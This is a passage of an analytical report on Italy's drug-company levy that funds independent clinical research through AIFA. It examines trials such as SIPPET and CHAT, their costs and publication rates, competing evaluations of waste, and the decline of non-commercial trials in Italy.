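Besides the blood cancer trials and a haemophilia trial discussed below, Traversa and colleagues singled out a fourth study, which tested a new gene therapy for children with adenosine deaminase (ADA) deficiency. These children lack an enzyme that immune cells need, and infections that are mild in other children can kill them. Some depend on regular injections of the missing enzyme. In gene therapy, doctors take cells from the patient's bone marrow, add a working copy of the gene for the enzyme and return the cells to the patient.

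Aiuti and colleagues gave the therapy to ten patients. After four years of follow-up, all ten were alive and eight no longer needed the replacement enzyme. The study had no control group, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large change in such a severe disease. But a study this small could easily have missed an uncommon side effect.

Companies had avoided the disease because it has so few patients. After the results came in, the Italian charity Telethon, which was already funding the work, reached an agreement with a pharmaceutical company to develop and market the treatment. Public and charitable money had already paid for the riskiest stage. The agreement is good for patients, who need someone to manufacture the therapy. But it also means that a fund for research without commercial interest can lead to a commercial product, and the health service may then have to buy a treatment it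 helped to develop.

The levy deserves only part of the credit, because AIFA joined an existing project to extend the therapy to more patients. The results came out in 2009 with four years of follow-up, so doctors must have treated some of the ten patients by about the time of AIFA's first call.

### Negative and uncertain answers

Six of the published rare-disease studies reported unfavourable results for a treatment that doctors were already using. Traversa and colleagues argue that such findings spare patients useless treatment and save money. These findings are also among the least likely to come from industry, because when doctors already prescribe a drug for a use that the regulator has not approved, the company gains few sales from a favourable trial and loses some from an unfavourable one.

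Other questions remained open when the follow-up ended in November 2015. An observational study, in which researchers record what happens to patients without assigning their treatment, had suggested that the drug mitotane delays the return of a rare cancer of the adrenal gland. AIFA funded a randomised trial to check this in patients at low to intermediate risk whose tumours had been completely removed. The investigators planned to spend four years enrolling patients and at least two more following them, and expected to finish at the end of 2015. The trial would have been too long for AIFA's 2025 call on antimicrobial resistance and precision medicine, which gives researchers 36 months in all.

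Independent researchers can find more patients for trials in common diseases, but they may still not find enough. *Rationale and design of an independent randomised controlled trial evaluating the effectiveness* (Nosè, Accordini and colleagues, 2009) describes an Italian trial called CHAT, for people with schizophrenia who still had symptoms while taking clozapine. Clozapine is the drug of choice when others have failed, but between a third and two thirds of patients don't respond well enough to it. Doctors often add another antipsychotic, with little evidence about which one to choose. CHAT compared the newer drug aripiprazole with the much older haloperidol, a comparison that aripiprazole's maker had little reason to risk.

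CHAT was run under a ministerial decree of December 2004 on independent trials of drugs already on the market. Under the decree, the health service pays for the drugs, ethics committees charge no fees, and local investigators earn credits towards continuing medical education. Nosè and colleagues explain that this allowed them to run the trial on a low budget and without drug companies. It is unclear whether the levy also helped fund the trial.

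The main outcome was whether patients stopped the assigned treatment within three months. Nosè and colleagues expected 25% to stop on haloperidol and hoped to see 10% on aripiprazole. They needed 194 patients with usable data to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so they aimed to recruit 216. As they had feared, they fell short and randomised just over 100. A trial of that size had an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 25% to 5%, but only about an even chance of detecting the fall to 10% that they had originally considered worthwhile, so a finding of no difference would leave doctors unsure whether there is one.

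CHAT also had no randomised group that continued on clozapine alone, so it could help doctors choose a second drug but not decide whether to add one. Nosè and colleagues knew of only one placebo-controlled trial of adding aripiprazole. In that trial of 62 patients, the drug did not improve overall symptoms after eight weeks, although it helped with some of them. Whether to add a second drug was therefore also an open question, and a trial that answered it might have saved patients from side effects and the health service from paying for the extra drug.

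### SIPPET and the choice of clotting factor

The best known of the trials, SIPPET, concerned haemophilia A. People with this inherited disease, nearly all of them male, lack factor VIII, a protein that blood needs to clot. In severe cases they bleed into their joints without injury. Regular injections of factor VIII prevent this. Manufacturers either extract the protein from donated blood plasma or produce it in genetically modified cells, in which case it is called "recombinant".

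In about 30% of previously untreated patients with severe disease, the immune system makes antibodies called inhibitors against the injected protein. The treatment then stops working properly, bleeding becomes harder to control, and costs rise steeply. Doctors had argued since the early 1990s over whether recombinant products cause more inhibitors than plasma-derived ones. Observational studies could not settle the question, because doctors may choose a boy's product based on how high they think his risk is.

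In *A Randomized Trial of Factor VIII and Neutralizing Antibodies in Hemophilia A* (2016), Peyvandi, Mannucci and colleagues removed that problem by assigning the product at random. At 42 hospitals around the world, they recruited boys under six who had never received factor VIII. They randomised 264 and analysed 251. They followed each boy until he had received 50 days of treatment, three years had passed, or he had developed an inhibitor.

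| Result | Plasma-derived | Recombinant | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys analysed | 125 | 126 | |
| Any inhibitor | 29 boys (26.8%) | 47 boys (44.5%) | 1.87 (1.17 to 2.96) |
| Strong ("high-titre") inhibitor | 20 boys (18.6%) | 30 boys (28.4%) | 1.69 (0.96 to 2.98) |

The percentages are cumulative incidences, which allow for boys followed for less than the full period. They imply about one extra inhibitor for every six boys who started on a recombinant product. SIPPET's result for inhibitors in general is therefore fairly clear. Its result for strong inhibitors, which do the most harm, points the same way but is inconclusive, because it is also compatible with no difference.

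A plausible explanation for the difference is that plasma-derived products also contain von Willebrand factor, another clotting protein, which seems to shield factor VIII from the immune system. In a later analysis of the same boys, the danger was concentrated at the start of treatment, with a hazard ratio of 3.14 during the first five days.

The result could matter most in poorer countries, because plasma-derived factor VIII is the cheaper product. On this evidence, health services that buy it to save money would also be giving newly diagnosed boys the safer initial treatment.

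### Who paid for SIPPET?

Traversa and colleagues list SIPPET among AIFA's projects, but companies with a direct interest in the result also helped fund it. When the trial was published, Università degli Studi di Milano (2016) announced that the Angelo Bianchi Bonomi Foundation was the sponsor, that the health ministry had given financial support, and that the companies Grifols, Kedrion and LFB had given unrestricted grants. LFB's *SIPPET* (2016) contains the same statement, which does not name AIFA. Perhaps the ministry's support included the levy money.

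Those three companies make all four of the plasma-derived products in the trial. No maker of the recombinant products is on the list. SIPPET therefore isn't a clear example of a trial that no company would pay for. Makers of recombinant factor VIII had nothing to gain from it, but makers of plasma-derived products stood to win back customers if the results favored their products, as they did.

Company money alone is not a strong reason to reject SIPPET's result. An unrestricted grant normally gives the donor no say over the study, and a foundation sponsored the trial. Researchers detect inhibitors with a laboratory test, which leaves little room for judgement. But the mixture of funders weakens SIPPET as evidence for the levy, because AIFA paid for only part of the trial and it is unclear whether the trial would have gone ahead without the companies.

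### Did regulators and doctors accept the result?

Within six weeks of SIPPET's publication, Germany's medicines authority asked for a European review. In *Factor VIII*, the European Medicines Agency disagreed with the trial, concluding in September 2017 that there was "no clear and consistent evidence" of a difference between the two classes and that doctors had no reason to change their practice. The agency had already re-examined its first recommendations at a company's request. The European Commission made the decision binding that autumn.

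The agency objected mainly that SIPPET had tested only a few products from each class. Products within a class also differ, so a class average may be a poor guide to a particular brand. The agency decided to judge each brand separately and to have manufacturers list inhibitors as a very common side effect in new patients.

SIPPET's own investigators defend the result in a ten-year review, *Shaping hemophilia care* (Peyvandi, Palla and colleagues, 2026), which compares it with four observational studies. The European agency considered the two earlier ones, CANAL and RODIN. The other two appeared after its decision, a French analysis in 2018 and an analysis of combined European and Canadian registries in 2023.

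| Study | Patients | Inhibitors on recombinant | Inhibitors on plasma-derived | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANAL | 316 | 29% | 21% | No |
| RODIN | 574 | 32% | 33% | No |
| SIPPET (randomised) | 251 | 45% | 27% | Yes |
| French registry | 395 | 32% (Advate), 50% (Kogenate) | 23% (Factane) | Only for Kogenate |
| European and Canadian registries | 1,219 | 27% | 20% | Yes, narrowly |

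The later evidence mostly supports SIPPET, though it shows a smaller gap. The French figures also support the European agency's point about brands, since the difference between the two recombinant products was larger than the difference between Advate and the plasma product. Peyvandi and colleagues write that SIPPET and related studies have "unequivocally" shown a lower risk with plasma products, which seems too strong given RODIN. The agency's advice that nothing needed to change also seems too strong, because it had one randomised trial and its other evidence came from observational studies, which are open to the bias that randomisation removes.

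Other bodies came closer to accepting the trial. The World Federation of Hemophilia's 2020 guidelines state that doctors cannot treat the two classes as equivalent in their risk of inhibitors, and recommend discussing both with families. In 2024 the International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis recommended plasma-derived products over standard recombinant ones for untreated patients with severe disease. The recommendation is conditional and covers only the plasma products that SIPPET tested.

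Peyvandi and colleagues cite a survey of American specialists in which 60% had reservations about SIPPET's design. Yet the respondents' reported use of recombinant products in untreated patients fell from 70% to 28%. The respondents belonged to a research society and chose to reply, so the survey may overstate the change in the United States as a whole.

The evidence of change is weaker in Italy, which had paid for part of the trial. Peyvandi and colleagues say that Italian centres chose plasma-derived products more often for new patients after SIPPET, citing a 2017 letter by Traversa and Trotta. Data from the national registry of bleeding disorders suggest that a large change was unlikely, at least at first. *Italian Registry of Congenital Bleeding Disorders* (Giampaolo, Abbonizio and colleagues, 2017) reports that plasma-derived products were already gaining share before the trial was published,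 rising from 19% of all factor VIII in 2011 to 23% in 2015. Almost all patients under ten used recombinant products.

Two years later that had barely changed. Abbonizio, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiological data and treatment strategies in children with severe haemophilia in Italy*, found that only five of the 174 children receiving regular preventive treatment in 2017 used a plasma-derived product. Many of the 174 had started treatment before SIPPET and had no reason to switch. The youngest children are more informative. Among those up to the age of three, plasma-derived products made up 4.9% of the factor VIII prescribed.

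These figures could miss some change. A boy on regular injections completes his first 50 days of treatment within months, and his doctor may then move him to a recombinant product. The registry data also leave out treatment in hospital. And 2017 was early to look for a change, and the European agency told doctors that year to carry on as before. Even so, a widespread switch among new patients should have produced a larger change in the figures.

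### Did SIPPET pay for the whole programme?

Traversa and colleagues argue that SIPPET alone could repay the entire rare-disease programme. Italy spent about €200 million on factor VIII in 2015, about 80% of its use was recombinant, and plasma-derived products cost at least 30% less. If every patient on a recombinant product switched, the yearly saving would be

€200 million × 80% × 30% = €48 million.

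That is three and a half times the €13.7 million that AIFA allotted to all its rare-disease projects from 2005 to 2007. Traversa and colleagues claimed only that one year's savings would exceed the programme's cost.

The arithmetic is right, but SIPPET does not justify switching every patient. It studied small boys who had never had factor VIII, so its finding does not help a 40-year-old man who has used a recombinant product for years without developing inhibitors. The health service could have moved him to a cheaper product without a trial.

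The registry shows roughly how much smaller the relevant group is. In 2017, children up to 12 received 11.1% of the factor VIII prescribed to people with severe haemophilia A, and children up to three received about 1.8%. The table applies these shares to the €200 million, using the proportion of recombinant products in each age group and keeping the 30% price difference.

| Who switches to plasma-derived products | Saving per year |
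|---|---|
| Everyone on a recombinant product | €48 million |
| Children up to 12 with severe disease | about €6 million |
| Children up to 3 with severe disease | about €1 million |

The last row is closest to what SIPPET supports, and at that rate it would take about 14 years to recover the €13.7 million. The figures are slightly too high because people with severe disease do not use all of the factor VIII. But they also leave out the main medical benefit: fewer boys would need expensive treatment for inhibitors.

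Messori, Peyvandi and colleagues included this benefit in a cost model in *High-titre inhibitors in previously untreated patients with severe haemophilia A* (2018). They assumed that a patient with strong inhibitors costs an extra €891,500, that a year of recombinant treatment costs €50,000, and that plasma-derived treatment costs 20% less. Over 15 years, treating the average patient would cost €846,829 with recombinant products and €644,782 with plasma-derived ones. About 60% of the €202,000 difference comes from the lower price of plasma-derived products and 40% from fewer patients developing strong inhibitors.

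Italy had 242 registered children up to 12 with severe haemophilia A in 2017, or about 19 for each year of age. If all 19 new patients each year started and stayed on plasma-derived products, the saving would be about €3.8 million over 15 years for each year's group. The savings from four such groups would cover the €13.7 million cost of the rare-disease programme. This estimate is much more modest than €48 million a year, but it would still be a good return.

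However, the case for keeping patients on plasma-derived products for 15 years rests on price and has little to do with SIPPET. The risk of developing an inhibitor is highest in the first days of treatment. A later study followed 87 patients who switched to recombinant products after their first 50 days, and only one developed a new inhibitor. If doctors used plasma products only for that early period, most of the saving on price would disappear. Fewer inhibitors would save about €1.5 million for each year's new patients, so it would take the savings from about nine years of new patients to recover the programme's cost.

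Even that depends on the least certain part of SIPPET's result. The model assumes that the difference in strong inhibitors, 28.4% against 18.6%, is real, although the trial could not rule out chance. SIPPET's investigators also helped to write the model and, for lack of published figures, agreed among themselves on the price gap and some other inputs. Messori and colleagues tested a wide range of alternatives, and plasma-derived products were cheaper in all of them, but none assumed that the two classes cause strong inhibitors equally often.

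Italy could have made these savings if its doctors had acted on the trial, but the registry suggests that few had done so by 2017. Emicizumab, an antibody that substitutes for factor VIII, became available in Italy in 2018 for patients with inhibitors, and doctors elsewhere in Europe have increasingly given it to new patients as well. In a European registry, 44% of previously untreated patients with severe disease were receiving it in 2022, and the incidence of inhibitors had fallen from 24% in 2016 to 6%. Peyvandi and colleagues warn that the drug may only delay inhibitors, since patients still need factor VIII for surgery and serious bleeds. But when a boy rarely needs factor VIII, the choice of type makes little difference to the health service's costs, so most of the saving on price has gone.

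## How much usable evidence did Italy get for the money?

The haemophilia and blood cancer trials were among 207 studies that AIFA funded in its first five calls. By early 2016, about half had finished and published their results, and about a fifth had stopped early. Two evaluations came out that spring. Traversa and colleagues judged the rare-disease studies a success, while the GIMBE Foundation, an Italian organisation that promotes evidence-based medicine, reported that millions of euros had been wasted. Both evaluations included the rare-disease studies, and much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count.

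### A fast start, then long gaps

Rasi (2010), then AIFA's director general, reported in *A cinque anni dal decreto sugli studi no-profit* that the calls of 2005 to 2007 funded 151 studies for about €77 million. A fourth call in 2008 raised the total to 189 studies. Of these, 64 dealt with rare diseases, 50 compared drugs or treatment strategies, and 75 looked at how doctors use drugs and how patients fare in ordinary practice.

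Sources disagree about the date of the fifth call. GIMBE (2015) and Traversa and colleagues put it in 2010, while the journalist Tognaccini, in *La ricerca indipendente?*, dates the funded studies to between 2005 and 2009. They almost certainly mean the same call, because GIMBE and Tognaccini both count 207 studies in all, which leaves 18 for the fifth call. *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)*, by De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues (2026), counts 282 studies in nine calls up to 2018. The first five calls funded 207 of these, the 2012 call 24 and the 2016 call 40, which leaves 11 for the 2017 and 2018 calls combined.

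| Call | Studies funded | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 54 | €35 million |
| 2006 | 51 | €29 million |
| 2007 | 46 | €13 million |
| 2008 | 38 | €13 million |
| 2009 or 2010 | 18 | under €10 million |
| 2012 | 24 | over €12 million |
| 2016 | 40 | €31.3 million |
| 2017 and 2018 | 11 | €6.5 million budgeted for 2018 |
| 2023 (two calls) | 6 | – |
| 2025 (rare diseases only) | 19 | €17.6 million |

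Nearly half of the 307 studies therefore come from the first three calls. AIFA then took more than three years to pick the winners of the 2012 call. It received 85 full proposals and in March 2016 announced 24 grants, worth over €12 million in total (AIFA, 2016).

Sandra Petraglia, who ran AIFA's research office, told Tognaccini that the fund had shrunk because companies were spending less on promotion. The research share of the levy had not changed. Lower promotional spending may explain part of the fall from €35 million to under €10 million, but it doesn't explain why AIFA left money unspent. According to GIMBE, a parliamentary question revealed that AIFA had never spent about €38 million meant for independent research from 2010 to 2015.

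Traversa and colleagues suggest that officials doubted the quality of independent research and lost patience when it produced no quick results. The second explanation is plausible because the studies were slow to publish. The first contracts date from late 2006, and the median time from contract to publication was 74 months, so a typical study from the first call would have appeared around the start of 2013. Anyone judging the programme in 2010 would have seen very few published results.

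In March 2016, AIFA's president, Mario Melazzini, promised a call that year and every year afterwards, according to AIFA's *Conferenza Nazionale GIMBE 2016* (2016). Many researchers applied to the 2016 call, and AIFA (2017) funded 40 of 343 proposals. It awarded about €17 million less than the €48 million budget GIMBE had reported for that call. AIFA budgeted only €6.5 million for the 2018 call, and the next calls came five years later. In its May 2026 list of procedures, AIFA (2026) describes the calls as periodic but impossible to schedule.

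The gaps have left few clinical trials under way. AIFA was funding 30 at the end of 2023 and 18 at the end of 2025. Delay also makes the results less useful. If a study from the 2012 call got its contract as soon as AIFA chose it and then took the median 74 months to publish, its results would have appeared in mid-2022, ten years after the call.

### How many studies reached publication?

Traversa and colleagues followed 62 of the 64 rare-disease projects, leaving out two that never had a signed contract. They searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for the lead researcher's name and words from the project title. They checked that each paper listed AIFA as a funder or closely matched the project's original description. By 30 November 2015 they had found a publication for 39 of the 62 projects, or 63%. For one of the 39, an investigator had only just submitted the paper.

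The figure of 63% understates how many will eventually publish, because the later projects had less time. Researchers had published 16 of the 20 studies funded in 2005 but only 8 of the 19 funded in 2007. Traversa and colleagues allowed for this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which combines the chance of publication in each successive month:

probability of publication by month *t* = 1 − (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

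Here *n* is the number of unpublished studies still being followed at the start of a month, and *d* is the number published during that month. If four of 40 studies are published, the chance of staying unpublished through that month is 90%. A 2007 study counts only for as long as the researchers followed it. The result is a 77% chance of publication within nine years of the contract.

This estimate assumes that the 2007 studies will eventually do as well as the 2005 studies. Its last part is also based on few studies, because only the oldest had been running for nine years.

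GIMBE's evaluation covers all 207 projects. Corrado Iacono, of an ethics committee in Bologna and Imola, checked whether each had started, finished and published its full results, not counting conference abstracts or protocols. The first row below is calculated from Tognaccini's figures, as the number of finished studies minus the number of those that remained unpublished.

| Status in early 2016 | Studies | Share |
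|---|---|---|
| Completed and published | 102 | 49% |
| Completed but unpublished | 22 | 11% |
| Still running | 36 | 17% |
| Stopped early | 44 | 21% |
| Never started | 3 | 1% |

The rare-disease studies seem to have been published more often than the rest. If they account for 39 of the 102 publications, researchers had published only 63 of the other 143 studies, or 44%. Part of the gap arose because the rare-disease studies all came from the first three calls, while the others came from all five, so some had less time to publish. Even so, the 63% that Traversa and colleagues found for rare-disease studies is probably too high an estimate for the whole programme.

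Among the rare-disease studies, researchers took longer to publish randomised trials than uncontrolled ones, so doctors tended to get the weaker evidence sooner. Researchers had published 21 of 39 randomised trials (54%) and 18 of 23 uncontrolled ones (78%). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and Traversa and colleagues found no difference in the probability of publication over the full nine years.

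### How much of it could doctors use?

Of the 39 publications on rare diseases, 23 offered only early support for a treatment and needed a further study to confirm it. The other 16 gave a firm answer, including the four that Traversa and colleagues considered potential breakthroughs. Going by the investigators' own conclusions, about a quarter of the 62 funded studies therefore produced results doctors could act on.

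AIFA had allotted €13.7 million to these projects, or about €860,000 for each firm answer. The full cost was higher, because charities, companies and the health service helped fund some studies, and hospitals already paid the doctors.

The price for the whole programme was probably higher still. If the same proportion of the 102 published studies gave firm answers, AIFA's first five calls produced about 42 for almost €100 million, or about €2.4 million each. This is a rough guess, because Traversa and colleagues classified only the rare-disease studies, and some of the 36 studies that were still running will have added to the total. €2.4 million would still be a reasonable price for evidence that changes how doctors treat patients.

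The rare-disease trials were also better designed than most in their field. Traversa and colleagues compare them with 2,759 rare-disease trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a large American registry. AIFA's studies had a median of 60 participants, compared with 29 in the typical registry trial, and 63% were randomised, compared with 36% in the registry. The published AIFA studies had usually recruited about as many patients as planned, with a median difference of five.

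Traversa and colleagues also point to the journals that published the research. The journals' median impact factor, which measures how often other researchers cite a journal's papers, was 5.4, and fewer than 7% of all journals scored higher. This suggests that editors and reviewers thought well of the work, but it is weak evidence that the work was useful to patients, since researchers often cite papers for reasons unrelated to treatment.

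### Where money produced no results

By 16 January 2016, AIFA had paid €9.57 million to the 44 studies that stopped early, an average of about €217,000 each. Tognaccini gives GIMBE's breakdown by cause of stopping.

| Reason for stopping | Paid by AIFA | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too few patients | €3.39 million | 35% |
| Drug or placebo unavailable | €1.33 million | 14% |
| Breach of contract | €0.90 million | 9% |
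| Problems opening trial sites | €0.57 million | 6% |
| Research question out of date | €0.49 million | 5% |
| Other | €2.88 million | 30% |

Recruitment was the main problem, as it was in the CHAT trial of schizophrenia drugs. GIMBE argues that better planning would prevent most early stops, because researchers could estimate beforehand how many suitable patients they will find. AIFA addressed this in its 2025 rules on showing that a hospital treats enough suitable patients.

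Italy lost €1.33 million because researchers could not get a drug or placebo, which is a weakness of trials that companies don't control. In a blinded trial the placebo has to look exactly like the drug, and often only the manufacturer can easily supply a matching pair. Rasi had warned in 2010 that non-profit researchers needed to budget carefully for blinding, packaging and shipping. GIMBE's breakdown does not show how often companies refused to help and how often researchers ran out of money. AIFA set aside a sizeable part of the 2012 call's budget for the cost of medicines, which would help when researchers were short of money but not when companies refused.

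Some studies lost their purpose while waiting to start. On average, 515 days (about 17 months) passed between AIFA's approval of a grant and the start of the study. In that time, another team could answer the question or a new drug could replace the ones being compared. Stopping a study is the right decision when someone else has answered its question, because continuing would waste more. GIMBE blames ethics approval and administration for part of the delay and wants both simplified.

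GIMBE counts another €4.66 million as potentially wasted because it went to 22 finished studies whose results had not been published. More than half of these studies had ended over two years earlier, but others were more recent and their results could well have been published since. Together with the money for stopped studies, this comes to €14.2 million, about 14% of the almost €100 million that AIFA had awarded.

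Tognaccini compares these figures with an estimate that 85% of all investment in medical research is wasted. The comparison makes AIFA look far too good, because the 85% includes money for badly designed studies and for questions that don't matter to patients, whereas GIMBE counted only money that led to no publication. GIMBE would count a published trial as a success even if it had too few patients to settle anything, while the 85% estimate would include it as waste.

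GIMBE also found that researchers had entered only 25% of the 207 studies in a public registry. Petraglia replied that researchers had to enter every experimental study in European and Italian regulatory databases, and that other registries were their own responsibility. The figure is low partly because 75 of the studies were on the use of drugs in practice, and many of those were probably not trials. But even if all the registered studies were among the other 132, fewer than half of those were registered. This is a serious fault in a programme meant to correct the industry's record, because people can't notice that a trial's results are missing unless they know the trial took place.

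### Why did the two verdicts differ?

The two sides define waste differently. GIMBE's president, Nino Cartabellotta, told Tognaccini that money is wasted if the study it pays for gives the scientific community no results, whatever the reason. Traversa and colleagues say that stopping a study did not waste public money. AIFA paid in instalments after checking that researchers had reached agreed milestones, and a hospital that stopped a study had to return any unspent money.

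That argument is only partly convincing. Refunds reduce the loss but do not eliminate it, because a hospital cannot return money it has already spent on salaries while looking for patients it could not recruit. It is unclear whether GIMBE subtracted refunds from its €9.57 million figure, so the real loss may be smaller.

In 2025 AIFA recovered €3.45 million in refunds from studies that had closed or had their budgets cut, almost as much as the €3.9 million it recorded that year as contributions to independent research. It can spend the refunds on new studies, but only once it opens another call, and in the 2010s researchers waited years for one.

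The evaluators also had different ties to the programme. Traversa was assessing a programme he had helped to run. He managed research and development at AIFA when it was choosing the early studies, according to Fedaiisf's *105 independent research projects financed by AIFA*. Tognaccini points out that the problems GIMBE found arose under Traversa and Carlo Tomino, who jointly answered GIMBE in the press in April 2016. His involvement matters little for the count of publications, which anyone can repeat, but more for the choice of which findings to call breakthroughs.

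GIMBE had no such role and paid for its own study, although it worked with AIFA. It supports an international campaign against waste in research, so it had reason to look for failures. Its results were also preliminary, and Tognaccini's article describes the methods in much less detail than Traversa and colleagues describe theirs.

The two sides disagreed less in substance than their tone suggested. Cartabellotta called the programme a virtuous model that had produced milestones of research, and wanted it to continue with better rules. GIMBE asked AIFA to fund only studies whose researchers had first reviewed the existing evidence, and to make registration and access to the raw data conditions of the contract. Traversa and colleagues wanted more calls. Both positions are reasonable, since a programme can pay for valuable trials and still lose a tenth of its money to studies that fail.

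AIFA accepted some of the criticism. Under its contracts since the 2012 call, it withholds the last instalment until the results appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Melazzini also said that researchers who broke the rules on timing and publication would in future have to return their grants, unlike in the past. This is harsher than asking for unspent money back. Strict enforcement could deter researchers from trials in which recruitment is uncertain, including many that companies avoid.

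Nobody seems to have repeated either evaluation with later data. A September 2026 paper by De Paola and colleagues, all of whom work in AIFA's trials office or did when they wrote it, still gives the rates that Traversa and colleagues found ten years earlier. AIFA counts 322 scientific publications from all the projects it has funded. This total does not show how many studies led to a publication, because one successful trial can produce a dozen papers and another none. AIFA monitors each project and writes a yearly report on the results, so it could presumably publish a list of every study's outcome.

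### Is this a good publication rate?

Publication rates depend heavily on the starting point of the count. Studies that never recruit enough patients count as failures if the count starts with all approved studies, but are left out if it starts with completed ones. Traversa and colleagues cite several comparisons, which the table sorts by starting point.

| Studies | Published | Length of follow-up |
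|---|---|---|
| **Counted from approval or contract** | | |
| AIFA rare-disease studies, 2005–2007 calls | 63% of 62 | up to 9 years |
| All AIFA studies no longer running, first five calls | 60% of 171 | up to about 9 years |
| Randomised trials approved by six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 2000–2003 | 59% of 894 | median 11.6 years |
| **Counted from completion** | | |
| AIFA studies, first five calls | 82% of 124 | varies |
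| Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health | 68% of 635 | median 4.25 years |
| Sample of trials in ClinicalTrials.gov completed by June 2007 | 46% of 677 | varies |

By the stricter measure, AIFA's record is about average. Its researchers published roughly the same share of their studies as researchers whose trials went through the six ethics committees, and they had less time to do it. However, many of AIFA's studies were not randomised, and among the rare-disease studies, the non-randomised ones were published faster.

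The programme did well by the more lenient measure. Teams published results from about four in five of the studies they finished, and more than a third of the unpublished studies were probably still within the normal time for writing up. Traversa and colleagues credit the contract, which required researchers to publish. They may be right, but the researchers also had the usual academic reasons to publish and no sponsor to object.

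AIFA's main weakness seems to have been getting studies finished. Of the 171 studies no longer running, 47 had stopped or never started, while 22 had finished but had not been published. Better screening of proposals and a reliable supply of drugs would therefore have added more evidence than stricter rules on publication.

### What would have happened without the levy?

No study shows how many of these trials would have taken place anyway. Traversa and colleagues argue that companies would have been unlikely to run many of them, which is convincing for trials of old drugs and trials in tiny groups of patients. However, some of the researchers AIFA funded could have applied for other public money. In 2015, according to GIMBE, Italy gave its research hospitals €161 million for their continuing research and put another €50 million into competitive health research, compared with €24 million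 for AIFA's programme.

SIPPET and the gene therapy study had other funders too, so the levy's contribution is harder to judge. AIFA's money may only have made such studies larger or faster. The levy could also have saved the government money, if ministers would otherwise have paid for the same research out of taxes.

Of the 85 proposals in its 2012 call, AIFA funded those that scored at least 12 and rejected the rest. Proposals just above and just below that score were presumably of similar quality, so comparing what happened to them would show how much difference the money made. If most of the narrowly rejected trials went ahead with other funding, the levy mainly changed who paid. The 2012 call alone is too small for a precise answer, but including the 303 unsuccessful proposals from 2016 would help considerably, and most of the studies have had time to finish.

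Such a comparison would still miss some effects. A regular fund may encourage hospitals to hire trial staff who then work on other studies, and an irregular one may discourage such hiring. GIMBE said in 2016 that it planned to estimate each project's value to science and to the health service, which would help assess the benefits.

### Independent trials are still rare in Italy

If the levy had greatly increased independent research, non-commercial trials should make up a larger share of drug trials in Italy than before it. Their share was larger for a few years. The table combines Rasi's figures up to 2008 with De Paola and colleagues' figures from 2022.

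| Year | Non-commercial drug trials | Share of all drug trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 96 | 17.3% |
| 2003 | 167 | 29.4% |
| 2005 | 212 | 33.2% |
| 2008 | 341 | 40.1% |
| 2022 | 124 | 16.4% |
| 2023 | 129 | 18.8% |
| 2025 | 154 | 18.6% |

The figures of De Paola and colleagues imply that 187 of 1,031 trials (18%) were non-commercial in 2024 and the first five months of 2026 combined. Including 2025, researchers without a commercial sponsor submitted 341 trials in the 29 months from January 2024, the same number Rasi gives for 2008 alone. The later figures include every application, whether or not AIFA approved it, so the real fall is probably somewhat larger. Among authorised trials only, the non-commercial share was 15% in 2022, the lowest on record, and 17.3% in 2023 (AIFA, 2025).

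The levy can't explain much of the earlier rise in the share of trials that were non-commercial. That share grew by 12 percentage points between 2000 and 2003, before any money from the fund reached researchers. Between 2005 and 2008 Italy had 1,090 new non-commercial trials, while AIFA's four calls funded 189 studies, of which perhaps 114 were trials. The ministerial decree of December 2004, which made independent trials cheaper to run, applied to far more trials than the fund supported. Non-commercial trials made up 37.4% of Italy's total between 2004 and 2009, compared with 20.6% in the European Union.

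AIFA attributes part of the recent weakness to European rules that took effect in January 2022 and became compulsory for new trials a year later. Researchers now apply through a single European system. Nisticò, AIFA's president, said that companies had benefited more from the simpler administration and that non-profit research had held up less well across the EU. This is plausible because a company's regulatory department can learn a new procedure once and use it for dozens of trials, while a hospital doctor may use it only once.

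But the decline began long before the new rules. Tognaccini reports that the number of non-profit studies fell by 38% between 2008 and 2012, when AIFA's calls were becoming smaller and less frequent. The levy had funded too few trials for the change in calls to explain most of the drop. AIFA also notes that researchers increasingly combine several studies into one complex trial, which lowers the count without reducing the research. Companies do this too, so it explains less of the fall in the non-commercial share than of the fall in the count.

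In 2010, Rasi listed other causes, including scarce funding, research scattered among too many small groups, and the lack of a national plan. De Paola and colleagues describe similar financial and organisational barriers today. They looked at 39 non-commercial rare-disease trials for which Italy led the European assessment, 32 of which took place only in Italy. One country seldom has enough patients for a large trial of a rare disease. Companies ran 409 of the 428 phase III rare-disease trials in Italy between January 2022 and May 2026.

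Companies sponsored 89% of all rare-disease trials in that period. Rare diseases made up 32% of company trials but only 18% of trials with non-commercial sponsors. Parliament reserved the extra 2% of the levy for rare diseases, which industry no longer neglects as a whole, although companies still have little reason to test old drugs or lower doses, or to study diseases with only a few dozen patients. AIFA's choice of projects therefore matters more, because funding a trial of a new patented drug may now duplicate what a company would do.

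The fund is too small to reverse the general decline by itself. At the current maximum of €1 million per trial, the €5 million that AIFA's board assigned to independent research in 2025 would pay for five trials a year. The separate rare-disease money could pay for another 13 if all of it went to clinical trials. The combined 18 trials a year would be about an eighth of the number that non-commercial sponsors submitted in 2025.

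## What have other countries done with similar charges?

Spain, the United States and Britain also make companies pay charges that support medical research. Unlike Italy, none of them bases the charge on what companies spend on promotion. The research ranges from independent comparisons of treatments to trials that companies run themselves. Belgium pays for independent trials from its public budget, so comparing it with countries that have a levy helps to show what a levy adds.

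| Country | Who pays | Basis of the charge | Who chooses the projects | Research the money supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Drug companies | Promotional spending, excluding staff | AIFA | Independent studies, rare diseases |
| Spain | Drug manufacturers and importers | Sales to the health service | Public bodies | Public biomedical research |
| United States | Health insurers and some employers | Number of people covered | A research institute | Comparisons of treatments |
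| Britain | Makers of branded medicines | Sales to the health service | Government | Mostly capacity for commercial trials |
| Belgium | The public budget | – | A public research centre | Independent trials of existing treatments |

### Spain's charge on sales

Spain introduced its charge in the budget law for 2005. Manufacturers and importers of medicines had to pay the state an amount based on their sales to the national health service. In June 2009 a court questioned whether a budget law could contain such a measure. Almost six years later, Spain's constitutional court, the Tribunal Constitucional, upheld the charge in *Sentencia 62/2015, de 13 de abril de 2015* (2015).

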